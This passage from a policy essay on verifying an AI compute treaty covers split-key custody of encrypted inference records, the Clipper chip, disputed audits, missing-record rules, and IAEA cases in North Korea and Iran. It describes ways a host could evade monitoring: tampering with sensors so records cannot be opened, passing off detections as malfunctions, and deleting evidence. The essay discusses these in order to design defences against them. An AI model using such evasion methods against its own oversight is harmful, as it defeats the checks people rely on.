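A neutral state could defend itself against spies better than a small organisation, but it might depend on one of the rivals for trade or protection. An existing international body would have experience with confidential data, but it might share staff, member states or computer systems with the inspectorate. A company would be easier to hire but also easier for a government to buy or coerce. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Its customers had chosen it partly because Switzerland was neutral.

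The two sides could avoid relying on one body by dividing the third share again. Suppose five organisations each held a piece and any three could act. If each had the same independent 5% risk, the yearly chance of a thief obtaining the third share would fall from 5% to about 0.12%. The yearly chance of a breach exposing this share and the inspectorate's, but not the host's, would be about one in 18,000. The host could nominate two of the five, the inspectorate two, and the four could agree on the last. The host's two nominees could then block an opening only with help from another member. But a panel would be slower, and two or three of the organisations might well use the same software, which would make their risks less independent.

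### Treaty teams and the Clipper chip

Gustavus Simmons, who discovered the hidden channel in signatures, also studied how treaty partners could share control of a secret. In one of his examples from the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each appoint a team of officials, and an action under a treaty requires at least two members of each team. The two countries can split the key between them by XOR, and each can then split its share among its own team with Shamir's method. This prevents three Americans and one Soviet official from acting together, which an ordinary 4-of-6 scheme would allow. If an AI host and inspectorate split their keys in the same way, one bribed official could not give away either side's share.

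Ingemarsson and Simmons's protocol is more flexible. Each participant contributes a random number, and the secret is all the numbers combined, so at first everybody has to agree before anyone can recover it. A participant can then divide its own contribution among others it trusts, who can stand in for it. As a possible compromise over its veto, the host could choose five friendly states and let any three of them act on its behalf if it refused to open a record. A guilty host would then need at least three of the five to refuse as well, and they might not want to share the blame.

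The best-known attempt to use split keys on a large scale was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls but let American police listen if they had legal authority. Each chip had a permanent key that the government divided into two parts by XOR. NIST kept one part and an office in the Treasury Department kept the other. With every call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Police who obtained both parts of the permanent key could recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

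Critics objected that both key holders belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so splitting the key protected the public from a rogue official but not from the government. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not check it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. Once the police had a chip's permanent key, they could technically decrypt all of its calls, including those made outside the warrant period.

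In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also found a way for users to encrypt calls as usual without leaving the police a usable key in the extra block. The receiving chip checked the block with a checksum only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. In 1997 eleven prominent cryptographers and security researchers warned that any large system for giving governments access to keys would be expensive and complex and would create new opportunities for abuse. By then the Clipper chip had failed commercially and the government had largely given up on it.

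Some of these criticisms apply less to an AI treaty. The host would have agreed to the scheme, both sides could inspect the method, and there would be at most thousands of sensors, not millions of telephones. A separate key for each record also avoids the permanent-key problem. Blaze's attack is still relevant, because a host could tamper with a sensor to make it produce ciphertext nobody could open. Opening a random sample of ciphertexts in the audit environment would probably catch this, unless the host spoiled very few of them.

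### Where to keep the ciphertext

Even with a split key, the host and the inspectorate have to decide where to store the encrypted records. If the inspectorate stores them at its headquarters, it will still have them even if its inspectors have to leave the host country, as IAEA inspectors had to leave Iran in 2025. But if someone steals a copy, nobody can retrieve it, and the thief can wait years for somebody to break the encryption or for enough key shares to leak.

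Public-key encryption makes the danger worse. In the toy version, anyone who can work out the private number 7 from the public number 17 can open every record without either share. Today's computers can't practically do this with large numbers, but a powerful quantum computer could, and splitting the key would then give no protection. The two sides could use a post-quantum method, though it would be newer and less tested. Alternatively, the sensor could split each record's key directly with XOR or Shamir's method, which no computer can break. It would then have to secretly deliver a 32-byte share of every key to each holder, which comes to 320 megabytes a day per holder at 10 million records a day.

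The Sandia devices avoid part of this problem by throwing away the temporary keys they use to agree on an encryption key. Coram and colleagues explain that an adversary who records the traffic and later extracts the device's permanent key still can't decrypt the recording. An archive of evidence can't be protected this way, because somebody has to keep the means to decrypt it until the retention period ends. The IAEA chooses key lengths mainly by how long the data has to stay secret. A report of a failing battery is sensitive only until someone replaces the battery, but a spy's conversation with an AI model could be sensitive for decades, and nobody can confidently predict a cipher's strength that far ahead.

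Cankaya's rule that even encrypted data must stay in the facility avoids these risks, and it has some support from nuclear practice. The IAEA notes that a state's secrets normally need no extra protection while they remain inside a secure facility that the state provides. Tolk and colleagues report that at at least one installation, the host country's own computers store the agency's signed data. Leaving the records on site is also much cheaper. The pessimistic estimate for a site with 100,000 chips was 1,260 petabytes of text a year, and the ciphertext would be at least as large.

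The drawback is that the host could destroy the records. The two sides could make this harder by keeping the ciphertext in a sealed room at the facility that neither could enter alone, as with the IAEA's jointly used equipment. Headquarters would hold only the hashes and the inspectorate's key shares, which a thief could not use without also getting into the room. The host could still seize the room by force, but not secretly.

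Negotiators can set different rules for different records. A registry of chip-hours is small and loses most of its commercial value within a few years, so the inspectorate could reasonably keep an encrypted copy at headquarters under a 2-of-3 key. Model weights and customers' conversations would do much more harm if they leaked, so they should stay at the facility, even though an expelled inspectorate would then have no copy of them.

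## Resolving a disputed verdict with the evidence that remains

Suppose auditors rerun one of the host's recorded jobs and get a different output from the one that left the building. The host may have used a forbidden model and logged an approved one. It may also be innocent, but the host itself stores most of the records that could show which is true.

### Innocent reasons for a failed audit

An honest host can fail an audit because of a hardware fault, a wrong log entry or a mistake by the screening software.

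Random hardware faults are rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At a site with 500,000 memory devices, that would mean roughly one error every three days. The site might produce 30 million records in that time, so an audit would almost never select the damaged one. A lasting defect is a bigger problem because one bad chip could spoil every answer it produced until somebody replaced it.

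Wrong log entries are probably more common. If a technician updated a server's software and forgot to log the new version, the rounding could change and many audits of that server's work would fail. Inspectors could test this by rerunning the jobs with the new version. If the results matched the recorded answers to the last bit, the declared model almost certainly produced the recorded answers.

Screening errors affect the rules that need judgment. For example, the record can be genuine and the rerun can match, but the AI inspector has mistaken a question about pesticides for weapons work. More computing may not settle such a dispute, and somebody may eventually have to read the conversation.

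No measured rate of false mismatches is public. If it were 0.1%, a site with 1,000 audits a day would have about 365 false alarms a year, so any single alarm would be weak evidence of a violation.

Counting the alarms would not be enough either. If a host broke the rules in 1,000 of its 10 million records each day, audits would catch about 37 violations a year and raise the number of alarms from 365 to about 402. Inspectors could easily miss that increase, because the number of innocent alarms would typically vary by about 19 from year to year by chance, and inspectors would not know the true error rate exactly. The inspectorate therefore has to find out what caused each alarm.

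### How excuses weaken deterrence

Cankaya does not try to make cheating impossible. He relies on an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied *covert adversaries*, cheaters who want to stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try again and again, but a covert adversary has to escape detection every time. Cheating is a bad bet for such a host if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

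Suppose the host would gain 10 from a violation and lose 100 if caught. A 30% chance of detection gives an expected loss of 30, so the host should comply. But if it could pass off four in five detections as malfunctions, the expected loss would drop to 6, which is less than the gain from cheating.

Blaming a malfunction becomes less believable each time a host does it. If the other side had an 80% chance of believing each excuse, it would have about an 11% chance of believing ten in a row. Plausible malfunctions are therefore most useful to a host that needs to cheat only a few times, for example to get one weapon design. They would be much less useful for hiding a training run that lasted months.

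Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a host cannot commit a large violation through many small ones without penalty. An honest host with careless technicians would also incur some of these penalties.

Treating every bug as a violation would be worse. Cankaya expects the resulting false alarms to bring down the agreement quickly, and cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

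### From a repeat check to an adjudicator

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for deciding whether the mismatch came from error or malice, but he doesn't specify what it should contain. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, starting with a request for clarification. Arms control treaties often provide a standing commission where the parties can raise such questions privately, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1972. If talking does not resolve the mismatch, the two sides could follow the steps in the table.

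| Step | What it reveals | Who can block it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | One more verdict | Either side, if its cluster objects again | Whether the fault was random |
| Use the third party's computer | Which cluster the third party agrees with | The third party, or the host by withholding the record | Whether one side's machine is faulty or dishonest |
| Open more records in the audit environment | A few more verdicts or a count of failures | The host, by withholding records | Whether failures follow one machine, software version or customer |
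| Admit a joint team | Whatever the team sees and remembers | The host, by refusing entry | Whether equipment, code and logs match the declaration |
| Disclose selected records to an adjudicator | The contents of those records | The host, by refusing to open them | Whether a violation occurred, in a form outsiders can check |

The host should have to stop deleting the relevant records as soon as a check fails. Otherwise, a host with a 30-day retention limit could prolong the dispute until the evidence was deleted.

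Repeating the check and consulting the third party reveal almost no sensitive data, so the audit environment can do both automatically. The third party's computer is most useful when the other two clusters disagree, but the treaty would then have to waive the rule that all three must agree and allow the third party's result to be released. If all three clusters reported the same mismatch from the start, a fault in one side's machine would be an unlikely cause, and the inspectorate could go straight to a wider set of records.

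Opening more records should reveal most honest mistakes. Suppose the inspectorate checks 1,000 other jobs from the same server and finds that every failure came after two o'clock on a day when the host updated its software. If those jobs match under the new version, the inspectorate can close the case. If the failures instead follow one customer across several servers, it can check everything that customer did. Random sampling would probably miss a weapon design that took only 50 exchanges, but if one of those exchanges does raise an alarm, the inspectorate can then find the other 49.

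Such an investigation is expensive, but Baker and colleagues see the expense as partly a good thing because it encourages the host to keep accurate logs. They compare the investigation to the IAEA's practice of taking a complete new inventory of a nuclear facility after some ambiguous findings.

A joint team would expose much more. Baker and colleagues propose letting people see the host's declarations gradually, starting with the host's own relevant employees. In the extreme case, the inspectorate would read the host's code directly and give up on confidentiality. People will remember what they learn this way, so the host has good reason to resist this step until the automatic checks have failed.

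*Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, part of the proposed treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would let a majority of an executive council order an inspection of a suspected site. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours, and both it and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. During the wait, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. This might stop the host from driving its chips away, but the host could still delete many records in 24 hours, and the inspectorate would need commitments to prove that the deleted records had existed.

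The proposal allows at most 20 such inspections a year in one country, though the council could change the limit. Suppose a site has 365 innocent alarms a year. If repeat checks cleared 90% of them, the third party's computer cleared half of the rest, and a wider set of records cleared 90% of what remained, fewer than two a year would be left for a joint team. But a country with 50 monitored sites would have about 90 a year, so either the automatic checks would have to be much better or most of these alarms would remain unexplained.

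A panel of lawyers and engineers from states outside the dispute might adjudicate. The host would open the commitment to the disputed record, and the panel would check it against the day's Merkle root. The inspectorate should choose which records the host has to open, since a guilty host would offer harmless ones.

Baker and colleagues also consider an emergency pause, in which the host turns off some or all of its chips during an investigation. Idling 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price they use in another estimate. That may be reasonable if the inspectorate suspects a dangerous training run is in progress, but it makes little sense for a violation that ended a year ago.

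### When the record is missing

A host could end this procedure early by saying it has lost the record. Under Cankaya's rule, a missing record counts as a failed challenge. Any design that leaves the records with the host needs a rule like this, because a guilty host would otherwise lose the records that proved its guilt. The rule should also apply to a host that refuses to use its share of a split key. Baker and colleagues note a precedent in nuclear inspection, where refusal to cooperate can support a presumption that the state has broken the rules. They add that a treaty could make refusal itself a procedural violation.

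An honest host that can't read one of its stored records would much prefer to be charged with failing to keep records than with a forbidden training run. Suppose one stored record in a million is unreadable. A site asked to produce 365,000 records a year would have about a 31% chance of at least one accidental failure, and 200 such sites would have about 73 failures a year in total. If each failure counted as proof of a forbidden training run, the treaty would probably not last a year. An honest host could accept a fine and a check of neighbouring records for a record-keeping breach. Repeated failures, or failures concentrated on one project, should carry a heavier penalty.

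The host can prevent most accidental losses by keeping a second copy on separate equipment, since both copies would rarely fail together. A fire or an intruder could still destroy both. The rule on missing records also gives a hostile state a reason to break in, because deleting records could make the host look guilty. One defence is to keep the second copy in a sealed room that neither side can enter alone.

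A treaty could also allow the host to lose a few records if it reported the losses before it knew which records the inspectorate would challenge. But allowing the loss of even one record in a million would let a site that produces 10 million records a day lose 3,650 a year, and designing a weapon might involve only 50. This allowance seems reasonable for the training limit, where a violation would leave a great many records, but risky for the ban on certain uses.

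When a conversation goes missing, the customer may still have a copy. If the host can rebuild the original network packets from that copy, the inspectorate can use the hash to check whether they are exact, so it would not have to trust the customer.

### What each kind of evidence can do a year later

Suppose that a year after a clean audit, researchers find a better way to recognise disguised weapons work, or a defector describes a project that nobody had thought to ask about. The inspectorate's options then depend on how it has held the data.

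| What the inspectorate holds | Reanalyse with better methods | Ask an unforeseen question | Convince a third state | Refute a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable archive | Yes | Yes, if the sensors recorded the answer | Yes, by showing signed records | Yes |
| Archive under its own key | Yes, while it has the key | Yes, while it has the key | Yes, after decrypting the records | Yes, while it has the key |
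| Archive under a split key | If enough key holders agree | If enough key holders agree | If enough key holders agree | If enough key holders agree |
| Commitments only | If the host produces the records | If the host produces the records | If the host opens the records | If the host kept the records |
| Verdicts only | No | No | Only if that state trusts the inspectorate | Only by citing the old verdict |

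Even a readable archive may not convince a third state, which could suspect the inspectorate of inventing the records. A signature from the sensor or a commitment from the host would show where the records came from.

Commitments are much better for clearing an innocent host, which wants to open its records, than for proving that a guilty one cheated. If the host refuses to open them, the inspectorate can show other states only that refusal.

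### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 the IAEA found a contradiction that preset questions might have missed. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it recovered about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Inspectors who asked only whether that plutonium existed would have been satisfied, because North Korea showed it to them.

The inspectors also wiped surfaces at the separation plant and sent the samples to laboratories abroad. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After one year there is about 5% as much americium as plutonium-241, after two years 10% and after three years 16%. The laboratories could use this ratio to date the separation. The samples indicated that North Korea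 had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste it had presented did not match its declared plutonium either.

To find out how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it thought North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency's governing board looked at American satellite photographs of the sites and backed the request. North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the board reported it to the UN Security Council. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and did not let inspectors set aside the ones that could have revealed the reactor's history. The agency never established how much plutonium there was, though American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

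An inspectorate that released only a preset verdict on the 90 grams would have recorded North Korea as compliant. An inspectorate with commitments could have asked the new question, but North Korea would probably have withheld the records, just as it refused to open the waste sites. The samples were valuable because they had already left the country and the laboratories could choose their own tests. The tests showed that the declaration was false but not by how much. The satellite photographs also helped to persuade the board.

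The case also shows a limit of deterrence through exposure. A covert adversary complies because it fears the consequences of discovery, but once the evidence was out, North Korea chose to defy the inspectors openly.

### Iran's sealed recordings

In Iran, by contrast, the host kept the evidence. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a temporary arrangement that kept the agency's additional cameras and instruments running, with the data stored in Iran under seal. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months but could not view the recordings. The agency hoped to use them to recover its *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken account of what had happened at the monitored sites, if Iran returned to the deal. Iran had said it would hand over the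 recordings if the United States lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise.

In June 2021 an incident damaged the cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israeli sabotage. When inspectors saw the four cameras in September, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two appeared intact, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. IAEA head Rafael Grossi called the footage's disappearance "very strange", Business Recorder reported. Iran let the agency install new cameras in December, but inspectors could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

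The agency reported that the remaining data could still help it check whether Iran's future declarations of centrifuge parts were consistent with what the cameras had recorded. Then, on 8 June 2022, Iran announced the removal of 27 cameras and two other instruments. The next day inspectors took down cameras in Tehran and Esfahan and left them there under seal, along with their recordings.

The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the seals stayed intact and monitoring resumed within three to four weeks. Grossi said a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to revive the nuclear deal, according to the Arms Control Association. The deadline passed, and that September he told the agency's board that inspectors would also have to establish whether the existing recordings were complete and accurate, The Jewish Press (2022) reported. The IAEA's *Verification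 and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that by May 2025 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about important parts of the programme, including centrifuge production.

There is no public sign that inspectors ever viewed the sealed recordings. Israel bombed the Tehran site in June 2025, so some of the recordings may no longer exist.

Commitments would have solved only part of this problem. If the cameras had sent daily hashes to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, the agency could have checked whether the surviving recordings were complete and unaltered, but it could not have recovered the missing footage from Karaj or learned what happened after the cameras stopped. An encrypted copy in Vienna under a 2-of-3 key would have survived the incident at Karaj and the bombing, and the agency and a third party could have opened it without Iran. Iran would probably have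 rejected this arrangement because it would have weakened Iran's ability to bargain with the recordings.

The larger cause of the IAEA's present difficulties is that inspectors have had no access to Iran's most important nuclear sites since the strikes of June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Better custody of the old recordings would not have shown where that uranium is now.

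### Why a host might want the evidence kept

Other governments will find a verdict more credible if they can examine the evidence behind it. A state asked to impose sanctions on a major trading partner would reasonably want more than the words "not compliant". But the inspectorate can keep that evidence only if hosts accept the treaty, and Iran's complaints show why some might not. The Business Times reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. When the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

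Holding less data would address only part of Iran's complaint. Spies would have less to steal, but military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and even a one-word verdict could be used to justify an attack.

Withholding evidence has not worked well for Iran either. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, and an innocent state in that position would have no easy way to clear itself.

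In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of its banned arsenal without inspectors present, and later it could not produce enough records to prove it. Its opponents treated the gaps as signs of hidden weapons, but American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but it then gave the IAEA operating records from its enrichment plant. Inspectors used them to check how much enriched uranium the plant had made, and found no reason to think that South Africa's declaration was incomplete.

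An AI host could face an accusation like the one against Iraq, for example if a rival claimed that the host had trained a forbidden model last spring. If the host kept its records and the inspectorate holds the commitments, the host can show an adjudicator what its monitored chips were doing. A host that deleted its records after 30 days can only deny the charge. Even with the records, the host could not prove that it had no hidden chips, but the rival would have to allege that separately and support the allegation.

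For most AI records, leaving the evidence with the host seems more likely to win agreement than keeping it in a central archive. But when a guilty host refuses to open its records, other states have to act on the refusal alone, and some will look for reasons not to. A treaty could make inaction harder to justify by setting the penalty for a refusal in advance.

The host should be free to keep its records longer than the treaty requires, as far as data protection law allows. It should also get a signed receipt for every commitment it hands over. Without a receipt, a hostile inspectorate could deny having received the hash that would clear the host.
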